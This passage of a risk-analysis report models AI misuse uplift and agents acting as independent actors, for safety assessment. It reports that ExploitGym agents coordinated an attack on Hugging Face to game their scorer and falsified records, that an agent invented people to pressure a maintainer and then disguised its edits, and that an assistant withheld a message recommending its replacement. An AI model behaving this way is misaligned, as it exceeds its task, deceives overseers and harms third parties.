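| Models carry out requests to cheat more fully than people do | Underpaying a small "tax" that goes to charity | Current agents with their usual safeguards |
| An incentive to win work makes confidence reports less informative | Multiple-choice mathematics | Human users and real losses |

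The first finding is the safest to carry over, though its size may not hold even if its direction does. It appears in two nearly separate bodies of research, and the four clinical studies without synergy in Campagner and colleagues' data are consistent with it. The decline in checking probably carries over too, since Swain and Guttmann's warning about relying on checkers concerned plant staff, who had far more at stake than a paid tester. The 5% catch rate should not be carried over, because it is specific to those testers and that screen.

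What would happen to dishonesty is much harder to predict. Köbis and colleagues note that behaviour in the die-roll task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, but those are also small offences. When more money is involved, both the temptation to cheat and the fear of prosecution grow, and an agent's log may make cheating easier to prove. Any of these could have the largest effect. The compliance and confidence results depend so much on the particular model that an analyst should measure them again for each agent.

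The payments company can test whether its reviewer stops a false transfer of 50,000 francs without letting the money go out. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text on the screen changed, and approving the command did nothing. The company can insert false payments in the same way, as long as approval triggers no transfer and the reviewer cannot tell which ones are tests. It should place some of them late in the day and base some on the agent's own past mistakes. If it inserts 100 and the reviewer approves 40, the approval rate for wrong payments is about 40%, give or take roughly 10 percentage points.

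This gives the company a figure for its own staff in ordinary work. It does not cover a principal who intends serious harm, because that person would want the dangerous action to go ahead. Trials of AI help with harmful tasks address that case.

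## Measuring what an AI agent adds to a harmful user

A payments reviewer who catches the agent's mistakes makes the pair safer, but someone using the agent to rob the company makes the pair more dangerous by catching them, because each mistake might otherwise have spoiled the theft. The joint failure formulas count the person as a safeguard, so they don't apply here. The analyst needs to know how much more harm this person can do with the agent than without it.

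Uplift is how much AI assistance increases what a person can do, or the harm an analyst expects them to cause. Analysis of the person and AI together is further along for misuse than for other risks from AI agents, probably because any question about misuse involves both. Fraud and hacking also existed long before language models, so there is some record of what people do without AI.

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly don't measure how much an AI agent adds to the harm a user can do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do and attach safeguards to each threshold. Knowing that a model has crossed a threshold isn't enough to estimate how much harm to expect, or how much of it the safeguards prevent. The US aviation regulator sets a more useful standard, requiring that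 failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues want to make similar claims about AI, such as 90% confidence that annual damage will exceed a billion dollars if a model scores above a certain level.

### From a benchmark score to an expected loss

Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that studies how to manage AI risk. They developed their method on cyberattacks and published the results in a companion paper by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each type of attack, the expected loss per year is

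Expected loss = actors × attempts per actor × P(success) × damage per success

The analyst estimates this once for a world without useful AI and again for a world in which attackers have it.

Murray and colleagues first chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then dropping combinations that were rare, unrealistic or nearly identical to others. Nine remained, ranging from amateurs who send deceptive emails to state agencies that spy on governments. In one scenario, used as an example below, a criminal group attacks small firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data so the attacker can demand payment.

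Murray and colleagues built their baseline models from figures on the number of attacks, their success and their cost, taken from security companies, police, government agencies and the specialist press. Most of the figures came from the previous two or three years, before attackers used AI widely. An expert reviewed each model. The success rates are probably the weakest figures, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

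An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its probability of success is a chain:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each *s* is success at one step, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection there. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the things attackers try to achieve. As in the joint failure formulas, each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Attackers who manage one difficult step are probably more skilled than average, so multiplying the average success rates would underestimate the probability of the whole attack. Murray and colleagues asked only for the probability of each step given the one before it, which is enough if nobody can complete a step without having completed all the earlier ones.

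To account for AI, Murray and colleagues measured its capability with two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench uses puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. For every factor in the formula, they then asked what its value would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to each of the five difficulty levels. When a new model comes out, an analyst can look up its score and read off the estimated risk.

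No data connect benchmark scores to the number of successful break-ins to company networks, so experts have to estimate the relationship. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and made a second round of estimates on their own.

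The last step is a simulation in which the computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert's answers because someone who expects AI to help with one step may well expect it to help with the others. Mixing experts' answers within a run would cancel out some of their disagreement and make the result look more certain than it is.

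For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues fitted a curve with the average

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where *m* is the best guess and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest values the curve allows. If the best guess is 20 and the range runs from 10 to 90, the average is 30. If the range runs from 10 to 30, the average is 20. The expected loss can therefore change a great deal even if nobody's best guess does.

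### Why modest increases add up

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises each of the four factors by a fifth.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 12 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $20.7 million |

No single 20% increase looks alarming, but the four together more than double the expected loss, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. An evaluator who tested only whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would find a rise from 5% to 6% and miss most of the added harm.

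The same applies to the probability of success. If an attack has four steps with probabilities of 50%, 50%, 50% and 40%, it succeeds 5% of the time. Raising only the last step to 48% increases this to 6%. If attackers already complete a step 90% of the time, AI help with that step can raise the overall probability by at most 11%, whereas help with a step they complete 5% of the time could raise it twentyfold. Murray and colleagues therefore saved their experts work by not asking about steps with a baseline of 85% or more.

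The multiplication is right only if each average describes the same group of attackers. Suppose the 20 new actors are beginners who succeed 2% of the time even with AI, while the original 100 succeed 6% of the time. The total is then $18.4 million. An analyst who measured success only among established criminals would overstate this total.

Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it, which is 1.2 in the example. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the total number of attempts, here 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Target uplift means attackers can go after larger or better-defended victims than before. It has no simple formula, but it might be why the damage per success rose. The distinction matters for defence because a company facing more attacks of the same quality may need more staff, while one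 facing better attacks may need different protection.

### What the nine cyber models found

Murray and colleagues' models showed a higher expected loss than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios when AI capability was set at the level of the best systems of October 2025. The estimates were higher still for AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. No single factor was mainly responsible for the increases across the scenarios, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI.

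| Kind of uplift | Result with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | Higher in seven scenarios, but not for data breaches or state espionage |
| Volume | Largest for phishing (deceptive messages) and data breaches, and lower than the baseline for state espionage |
| Target | No clear sign in ransomware, and mixed results for attacks on infrastructure |

The seven-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it looks. Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the nine are not a fair sample of cyberattacks. The human experts also estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. The same model's Cybench score set the October 2025 level, so it was in effect estimating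 its own usefulness to criminals. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The expected loss fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts said this was because AI tools of the time could mislead or slow down a skilled attacker. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues also traced the fall to the experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Such ranges lower the average in the way shown above, so some of the apparent decline in risk may come from the shape of the experts' distributions.

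Human experts and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their figures can be compared directly. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

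The human experts also disagreed, particularly about quantities and about more capable AI. Their average for total risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very high values pulled it up. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline they had just read, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

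The benchmarks don't fit every scenario either. Neither one tests the ability to deceive people, yet phishing was the scenario with the largest uplift. For phishing, the score only roughly indicated general AI ability, and the rest of the estimate came from the estimators' judgment.

Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first. This seems right for differences that persist under different assumptions, though a ranking is doubtful if it depends on which group did the estimating. The more lasting benefit may be that experts can see which factor they disagree about. A numerical forecast can also be checked against what happens. If a model predicts ten times the damage and losses barely change, its makers know they have to revise it.

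The scores are out of date. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% by October 2025. The best BountyBench score that Murray and colleagues used was 12.5%. Newer models have scored higher on both benchmarks, so the October 2025 results should not be read as describing current risk. An analyst can still use the method by looking up the estimates for a higher score. But once models solve nearly everything in a benchmark, its scores no longer show which model is more capable, and the mapping needs harder tasks and new estimates.

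The models leave out any response by defenders, who also have AI, and assume that attackers can use everything the AI is able to do. Both tend to raise the estimated harm. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance of getting past the developer's safeguards. This factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds. In the invented example, suppose safeguards stop 70% of would-be attackers from using the AI, and those people do only what they would have done without it. The expected loss is then $10 million + 0.3 × $10.7 million = $13.2 million. Multiplying the whole $20.7 million by 0.3 would give $6.2 million, which would be correct only if the safeguards also prevented 70% of the losses that attackers cause without AI.

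### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

An experiment can replace some of these estimates. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work, with safe materials, on five tasks that together represent building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what AI could add without that safeguard.

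Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This was the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Nine successes are too few to establish that AI made no difference. The ratio between the two groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

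Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, although this too could be chance. People with AI also had higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. They also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

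The chain formula requires each task's effect on people who have already completed the earlier tasks. The figure of 1.4 covers everyone in the trial, so it cannot be entered three times, once for each task, to get an uplift of nearly 3. Hong and colleagues estimate an uplift of 1.32 for completing all three central tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The participants' behaviour helps explain the small effect. The models often suggested the wrong materials or genetic sequences, and novices could not easily tell. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Using the models more did not predict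 success at growing cells.

A null result with mid-2025 models shows that giving beginners a chatbot was not enough to make them competent. With eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and no safety classifiers, 73 of 77 people failed to complete the central tasks. The result also shows that a model's high score on written biology questions is a poor guide to what a novice can do with its help.

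The trial provides much less evidence about the worst case. It measured the average effect on paid volunteers, most of them students, whereas a serious attack might involve a trained scientist or an unusually determined amateur. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may benefit more, because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. They also warn that later models, specialised biology tools and greater familiarity with AI could change the result. But the trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials or combine the tasks into one project.

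Before the trial, a panel of specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The second figure was about five times too high. But the predictions implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval. The panel clearly underestimated how hard the work was, but the trial doesn't show whether they misjudged the uplift. This is a reason to ask experts for the baseline and the uplift separately, as SaferAI does, and to replace their baseline estimates with data wherever possible.

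Trials can supply only part of the risk calculation. Hong and colleagues measured the probability that one kind of person succeeds at certain steps. They couldn't measure how many people would make an attempt, how often they would try or how much damage would follow, so those factors still need other evidence. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, and John Halstead have tried to connect people's abilities to the overall risk in biology. Murray and colleagues report that the pair estimated how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI increased the share of science undergraduates able to make a dangerous pathogen by ten percentage points.

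### When the agent does most of the work

In two reported cyberattacks, the agent did most of the work, whereas in the laboratory people did everything by hand and the AI gave advice. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort.

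In this operation, the people approving the agent's steps were the attackers. They chose the targets, then decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six important decisions per target. In one stage, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

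The operators also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. They had to mislead Claude about the purpose of the work, since its training would otherwise have led it to refuse. The person and the agent therefore did not share a goal in the sense of the earlier checklist. The operators knew something the agent didn't, which reverses the usual problem of delegation, where the agent knows things its principal doesn't.

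The figure of 80–90% is the AI's share of the work, whereas uplift depends on what the group would have achieved without AI. A calculator does nearly all the work of adding up a bill, even for someone who could have done it in their head. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so it could presumably have broken into some of these organisations anyway. Anthropic also claims that less experienced groups could now carry out attacks on this scale. That may be true, but this campaign isn't evidence for it, because the group behind it was experienced.

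The figure is more informative about the volume of attacks. If people's time were the only limit, and they now had to supply only 10–20% of the effort per target, the same group could attack five to ten times as many targets. This is probably an overestimate, because some of the agent's work was wasted effort that a human team would never have done. Still, it suggests that agents may greatly increase the number of attempts per actor. In Murray and colleagues' models, the number of attempts was never the main source of uplift, partly because the simulated experts expected more attempts to attract the police. This campaign gives some support to that expectation, since its sustained activity led Anthropic to detect it.

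The later case involves a criminal rather than a state. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack that a language model ran from beginning to end. The agent broke into one system, used it to reach a company's production database, encrypted some of the data, deleted more and left a ransom note. It carried out more than 600 separate actions, and at one point it diagnosed and fixed a failed step in 31 seconds. None of the techniques was new, and the weaknesses it exploited were well known.

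Clark concludes that running ransomware now takes no more skill than running an agent, but the attack Sysdig documented shows that an agent can carry out the technical steps, not that an unskilled person could have arranged it. Clark told CyberScoop, in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that a person had set up the operation, provided the servers and chosen the victim, although Artzt and deVadoss's *Agentic AI and the law* describes an attack with "no person directing it". The agent also used an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it steal, so someone may have obtained it beforehand. Sysdig doesn't know who the operator was or what instructions the agent had.

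| | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Ransomware attack, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What people supplied | Targets, custom software to direct the agent, approvals and checking | A victim, servers, the set-up and possibly a password |
| What the agent did | An estimated 80–90% of the tactical work | The technical steps, from the break-in to the ransom note |
| Where the agent failed | It overstated or invented findings | It kept no copy of the key needed to restore the data |
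| Who reported it | The company that makes the model | A company that sells security software |

The lost key shows that the harm an attack does is different from the attacker's success. The victim could not have recovered the data even by paying, which made the damage worse but also left the extortionist with little to offer in return for a ransom. An analyst who counted only ransoms paid would record a failed attack, but the damage term in SaferAI's formula should include the destroyed database.

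### Measuring uplift for an autonomous agent

When an agent can do most of an attack, a ratio between "with AI" and "without AI" becomes hard to interpret. Consider some invented results from a simulated attack:

| Who attempts it | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Novice alone | 0.01% |
| Agent alone, given only a goal | 8% |
| Novice with the agent | 9% |
| Expert alone | 20% |
| Expert with the agent | 30% |

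The agent makes the novice 900 times as likely to succeed and the expert only 1.5 times as likely. Yet it adds about the same expected harm per attempt, because it raises the novice's chance of success by 9 percentage points and the expert's by 10. If the novice's own success rate were zero, the ratio would be undefined. Murray and colleagues have this problem with attacks that nobody currently attempts, where the baseline number of actors is zero. It is therefore safer to report the added expected loss alongside any ratio.

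The novice's result is also barely better than the agent's own. Testing the agent alone would therefore give nearly the right answer for the novice, but it would badly underestimate what the expert could do. The case for testing people and AI together is strongest when the person still contributes something the agent lacks. When they contribute only harmful intent and access to the agent, their skill stops mattering, and the largest uncertainty becomes how many such people there are, which the die-roll experiments can't measure.

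An evaluator could find out which situation applies by varying what the person contributes. The agent would first get only a goal, then also the kind of access or information a criminal might buy, and finally the help of an expert who corrects its mistakes. In both reported attacks, outsiders know least about what the person contributed.

Cost may be a better measure than success for some of these cases. If an agent makes each attempt much cheaper but no more likely to succeed, a comparison of success rates will show no uplift, even though the number of attacks may rise sharply. An attack that is cheap to repeat against a common weakness can also hit many victims at once, which affects how their losses add up. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who used more than 12,000 real incidents to identify the steps that take at least a tenth of an attacker's resources,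 then estimated how much cheaper AI makes those steps. Murray and colleagues themselves prefer probabilities because they apply to more kinds of risk.

SaferAI's formula assumes that the agent is working towards the attacker's goal. It has no term for damage that the principal didn't ask for, which an agent can also cause when its principal is honest.

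## When the agent must be modelled as an actor of its own

When an agent keeps working towards something its honest principal never asked for, the analyst needs to model it as a separate actor with its own objective, because neither the joint failure formulas nor the misuse formulas fit. "Objective" here means that the agent's steps lead towards a particular result, and that if someone blocks one route it tries another. The calculation is the same whether or not the agent wants anything in the human sense.

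### The case for a separate actor

Training may reward something slightly different from what a principal wants, so an agent can end up with an objective the principal doesn't share. It can also finish a task before anyone has time to look, and it can work with other agents, so a check designed for one agent has to withstand hundreds. In that situation it makes little sense to divide the harm into the agent's errors and the reviewer's misses, because the agent never submitted a proposal for review.

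METR, a non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI systems, has looked for such agents inside the companies that build them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of actual incidents, is more reassuring. It includes 25 incidents in which an agent exceeded its task and took steps to hide this, but those steps could have fooled the user on closer review in only five of them. No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

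The choice of model affects what an analyst looks for and what they recommend.

| | Pair model | Independent-actor model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | One member makes an error and the other doesn't catch it | The agent has an objective its principal doesn't share, and enough access to pursue it |
| Evidence needed | Error rates, and how often the reviewer catches this agent's errors | What the agent did when blocked, its written reasoning, any concealment or cooperation with other agents, and what its training rewarded |
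| Safeguards | A more accurate agent, better review, fewer and larger decisions | Narrow permissions, spending limits, separation between agents, monitoring the agent can't alter, and a quick way to stop it |

The evidence for the independent-actor model is much harder to get. Most of the items in that column come from METR's proposal for investigating incidents, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A company that only uses an agent usually can't see how the developer trained it, so it will have to apply the independent-actor model without some of the evidence.

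### The Hugging Face incident

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what went wrong. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

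Their objective was a passing score. Each agent had instructions to use one specified flaw and a warning that any other method would fail. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete that way, and they looked for another way to pass. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes them as trying to find or steal the solutions. On either account, the agents pursued a score that OpenAI valued only as a measure of their abilities. Neither report suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face, which shows that an objective doesn't have to be hostile to cause an attack.

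The attack was much faster than OpenAI's response. By OpenAI's account, the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several of Hugging Face's server clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack on 20 July, after an alert the day before. Its staff therefore had no chance to act as reviewers for this attack, so in the act-and-review formula the probability that a harmful action would get past them was 1.

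The agents also organised themselves. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in. One agent assigned many of the earlier tasks, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. To help the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but took part anyway. The forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

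The numbers are more reliable than the explanations of why agents joined. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read most of them, using a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught several errors in the resulting analysis and expect that others remain. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers say the text notes any removal that matters to their conclusions.

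None of this makes OpenAI a malicious principal. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed it had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But OpenAI's staff did a good deal to make the attack possible. They had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. They had trained the main model to be highly persistent, and its training had sometimes rewarded it for probing systems outside its task. They also gave agents tasks that probably had no solution. No model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

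OpenAI's staff could also have intervened earlier. On 27 June, an alert led them to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already exchanging messages, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. After a second alert on 5 July, they took the affected service offline, but the tests resumed two days later. People therefore contributed to this incident through the set-up and supervision, but nobody gave an instruction that would have led to the attack if followed.

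### The 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

A second case came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

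AISI gives the number of runs for two of the models, and the other figures follow by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within the intended scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models with safety training needed that instruction. It also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. The actions began on 25 July and the alert came on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour.

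All of these were people's decisions or mistakes, and the human share looks larger than at OpenAI in one respect, because AISI's agents did things that nobody had explicitly forbidden, whereas OpenAI's agents broke an explicit restriction on how to do their task. But AISI says the set-up "does not fully explain" what happened, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI also can't tell when the agent understood that its targets were real. An agent that mistakes real people for characters in an exercise is still dangerous, but it has a different fault from one that knowingly deceives them.

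A company can't use the 8% to estimate how often an agent would do such things in its office. The figure is also an imprecise estimate for AISI's conditions, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort.

### Accidents and goal-directed departures

A departure can be a mistake. *Risk Decomposition*, an undated online guide to the risks of delegation, separates accidents, in which a system fails to achieve the intended goal, from "defection", in which it effectively pursues something other than its principal's interests. An agent that pays the wrong supplier because two names look alike has had an accident, but the same payment is a goal-directed departure if the agent makes it so that its monthly figures look better.

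The agent's response to a refusal can help distinguish a mistake from deliberate pursuit of a goal. If the agent confused two names, it will usually stop once the reviewer rejects the payment. An agent that is pursuing the payment may split it in half or resubmit it with a different description. At AISI, after someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, which is hard to explain as a mistake.

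The distinction matters because a more capable agent generally makes fewer mistakes but may also be better at pursuing the wrong objective. *Risk Decomposition* suggests that accidents make up about 60% of the risk from agentic systems, and 40% of the risk from agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results. It marks these figures as highly uncertain and gives no data for them, so they are useful only as an example of what an analyst would want to know.

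*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of simulated workplaces and collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models. Six features were strategic, such as a threat to replace the agent, and should matter to an agent protecting a goal. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text and instructions about how independently to act. The two groups explained unsanctioned behaviour about equally well. If such behaviour came mainly from agents protecting their own goals, the strategic features should have mattered more. The study also found no sign that strategic features matter more in more capable models, though those models did seem to react more strongly when their goals conflicted with people's. It therefore remains plausible but unproven that unsanctioned behaviour driven by an agent's own goals grows with capability.

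Coordination doesn't prove that agents share a goal. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) focus on unreliable agents in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* because they judged that most risk to organisations at the time came from agents' lack of ability. They warn that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. Agents can accidentally do a lot of damage as a group when they pass on one another's errors, or when they agree on a wrong answer because each treats the others' agreement as evidence.

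### Why a measured catch rate may not apply

The reviewer at the payments company in the earlier example caught 80% of wrong payments. That average can hide differences between times of day or kinds of payment. These differences hardly matter for accidents, as long as the accidents occur evenly across the month. But an agent that chooses when to act, or what the reviewer sees, can change the share of wrong payments the reviewer catches.

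Suppose that 800 of the month's 1,000 payments arrive at quiet times, when the reviewer catches 90% of the bad ones. The other 200 arrive in a rush on Friday afternoons, when the reviewer catches 40%. The average catch rate across all payments is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

| Ten bad payments in a month | Reviewer catches | Get through |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, spread evenly | 80% | 2 |
| The agent submits all ten on Friday afternoons | 40% | 6 |
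| It also writes the summaries and leaves out the warning signs | 10% (assumed) | 9 |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row. If the company tested them by inserting false payments at random, it would measure 80%, which is right for accidents and far too high for the other two cases. A better test would put false payments where review is weakest and have someone playing the agent write the summaries.

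Real reviewers vary enough for this to matter. Anthropic's paid testers were much more likely to refuse a dangerous command early in a session than late in one, so an agent that waited would have been less likely to be refused. An agent can also keep a reviewer from seeing something. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, an assistant decided which messages a chief executive needed to see, and its unsanctioned act was to withhold one recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The executive could not have caught this by reading the other messages more carefully.

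There is less evidence that current agents time their actions to avoid human review. In Järviniemi and colleagues' tests, the four features with the largest effects did not include whether a prompt implied that people would check the model's actions. The Hugging Face agents put a lot of effort into falsifying records of what they had done, and Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. But these were small trials, and the agents meant to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people.

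When a reviewer catches an accident, they have corrected one payment, but a persistent agent may try again. If the reviewer catches each attempt with 80% probability, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the company suspends the agent after the first catch, the chance falls to 20%, because the agent then succeeds only if its first attempt does. A suspicious catch is therefore a good reason to stop the agent and investigate. OpenAI's staff made such a catch on 27 June and let the run continue.

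### The agent and the organisation as one unit

Many people would object that none of this requires a new kind of actor, because people still set the objective, grant the access and decide how closely to supervise. Jungco takes this view of the AISI findings in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, arguing that autonomy leads to incidents when continuous oversight doesn't match an agent's objective, tools and permissions. If that is right, the analyst should keep a joint unit but expand it to include the whole organisation that runs the agent.

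The best evidence for this reply comes from an experiment OpenAI ran after the attack, which measured how readily a model would compromise computer systems while working on ExploitGym. This tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's ordinary products. These are preliminary results from a company with an interest in showing that its products are safe, but even a much smaller effect would mean that the organisation's choices matter a great deal. Supervision also mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An analysis that blamed only the model would miss the effects of product design and supervision, along with most of the available remedies.

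The reply explains less when different agents behave differently in the same organisation. AISI gave all seven models versions of the same challenge, yet Mythos 5 took almost all of the unsanctioned actions, and five models took none. The set-up can't explain that difference unless Mythos 5 happened to get most of the faulty prompts. The comparison is rough because the runs weren't independent, but a company choosing between these models would want to know about the difference.

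People also only partly set the objective. OpenAI's staff gave each agent its original task, but by the time of the attack, many agents were working on assignments from other agents. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in this way when given a tool for it, and believes the behaviour carried over to improvised channels. So the organisation did influence how the agents cooperated, but through training months earlier.

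That raises the question of which organisation to include. OpenAI both trained and tested its models, but AISI tested a model that Anthropic had trained, and the payments company would also be using a model that another organisation had trained. The company's managers can control what the agent can access and who monitors it, but not the tendencies it already has when they deploy it. How to divide responsibility among the organisations is partly a legal question.

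Changing the set-up in OpenAI's experiment and changing the model in AISI's test each made a large difference. It makes sense to draw the boundary around the agent and the organisation, because most of the remedies are there, and to model the agent as a separate actor inside it. The earlier test for choosing a model leads to the same arrangement.

### Combining the two models

An analyst doesn't have to decide in advance that an agent will always stay within its instructions or always depart from them. The two models can each cover the cases they fit:

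Total risk = P(no departure) × risk of the pair + P(departure) × risk of the agent acting alone

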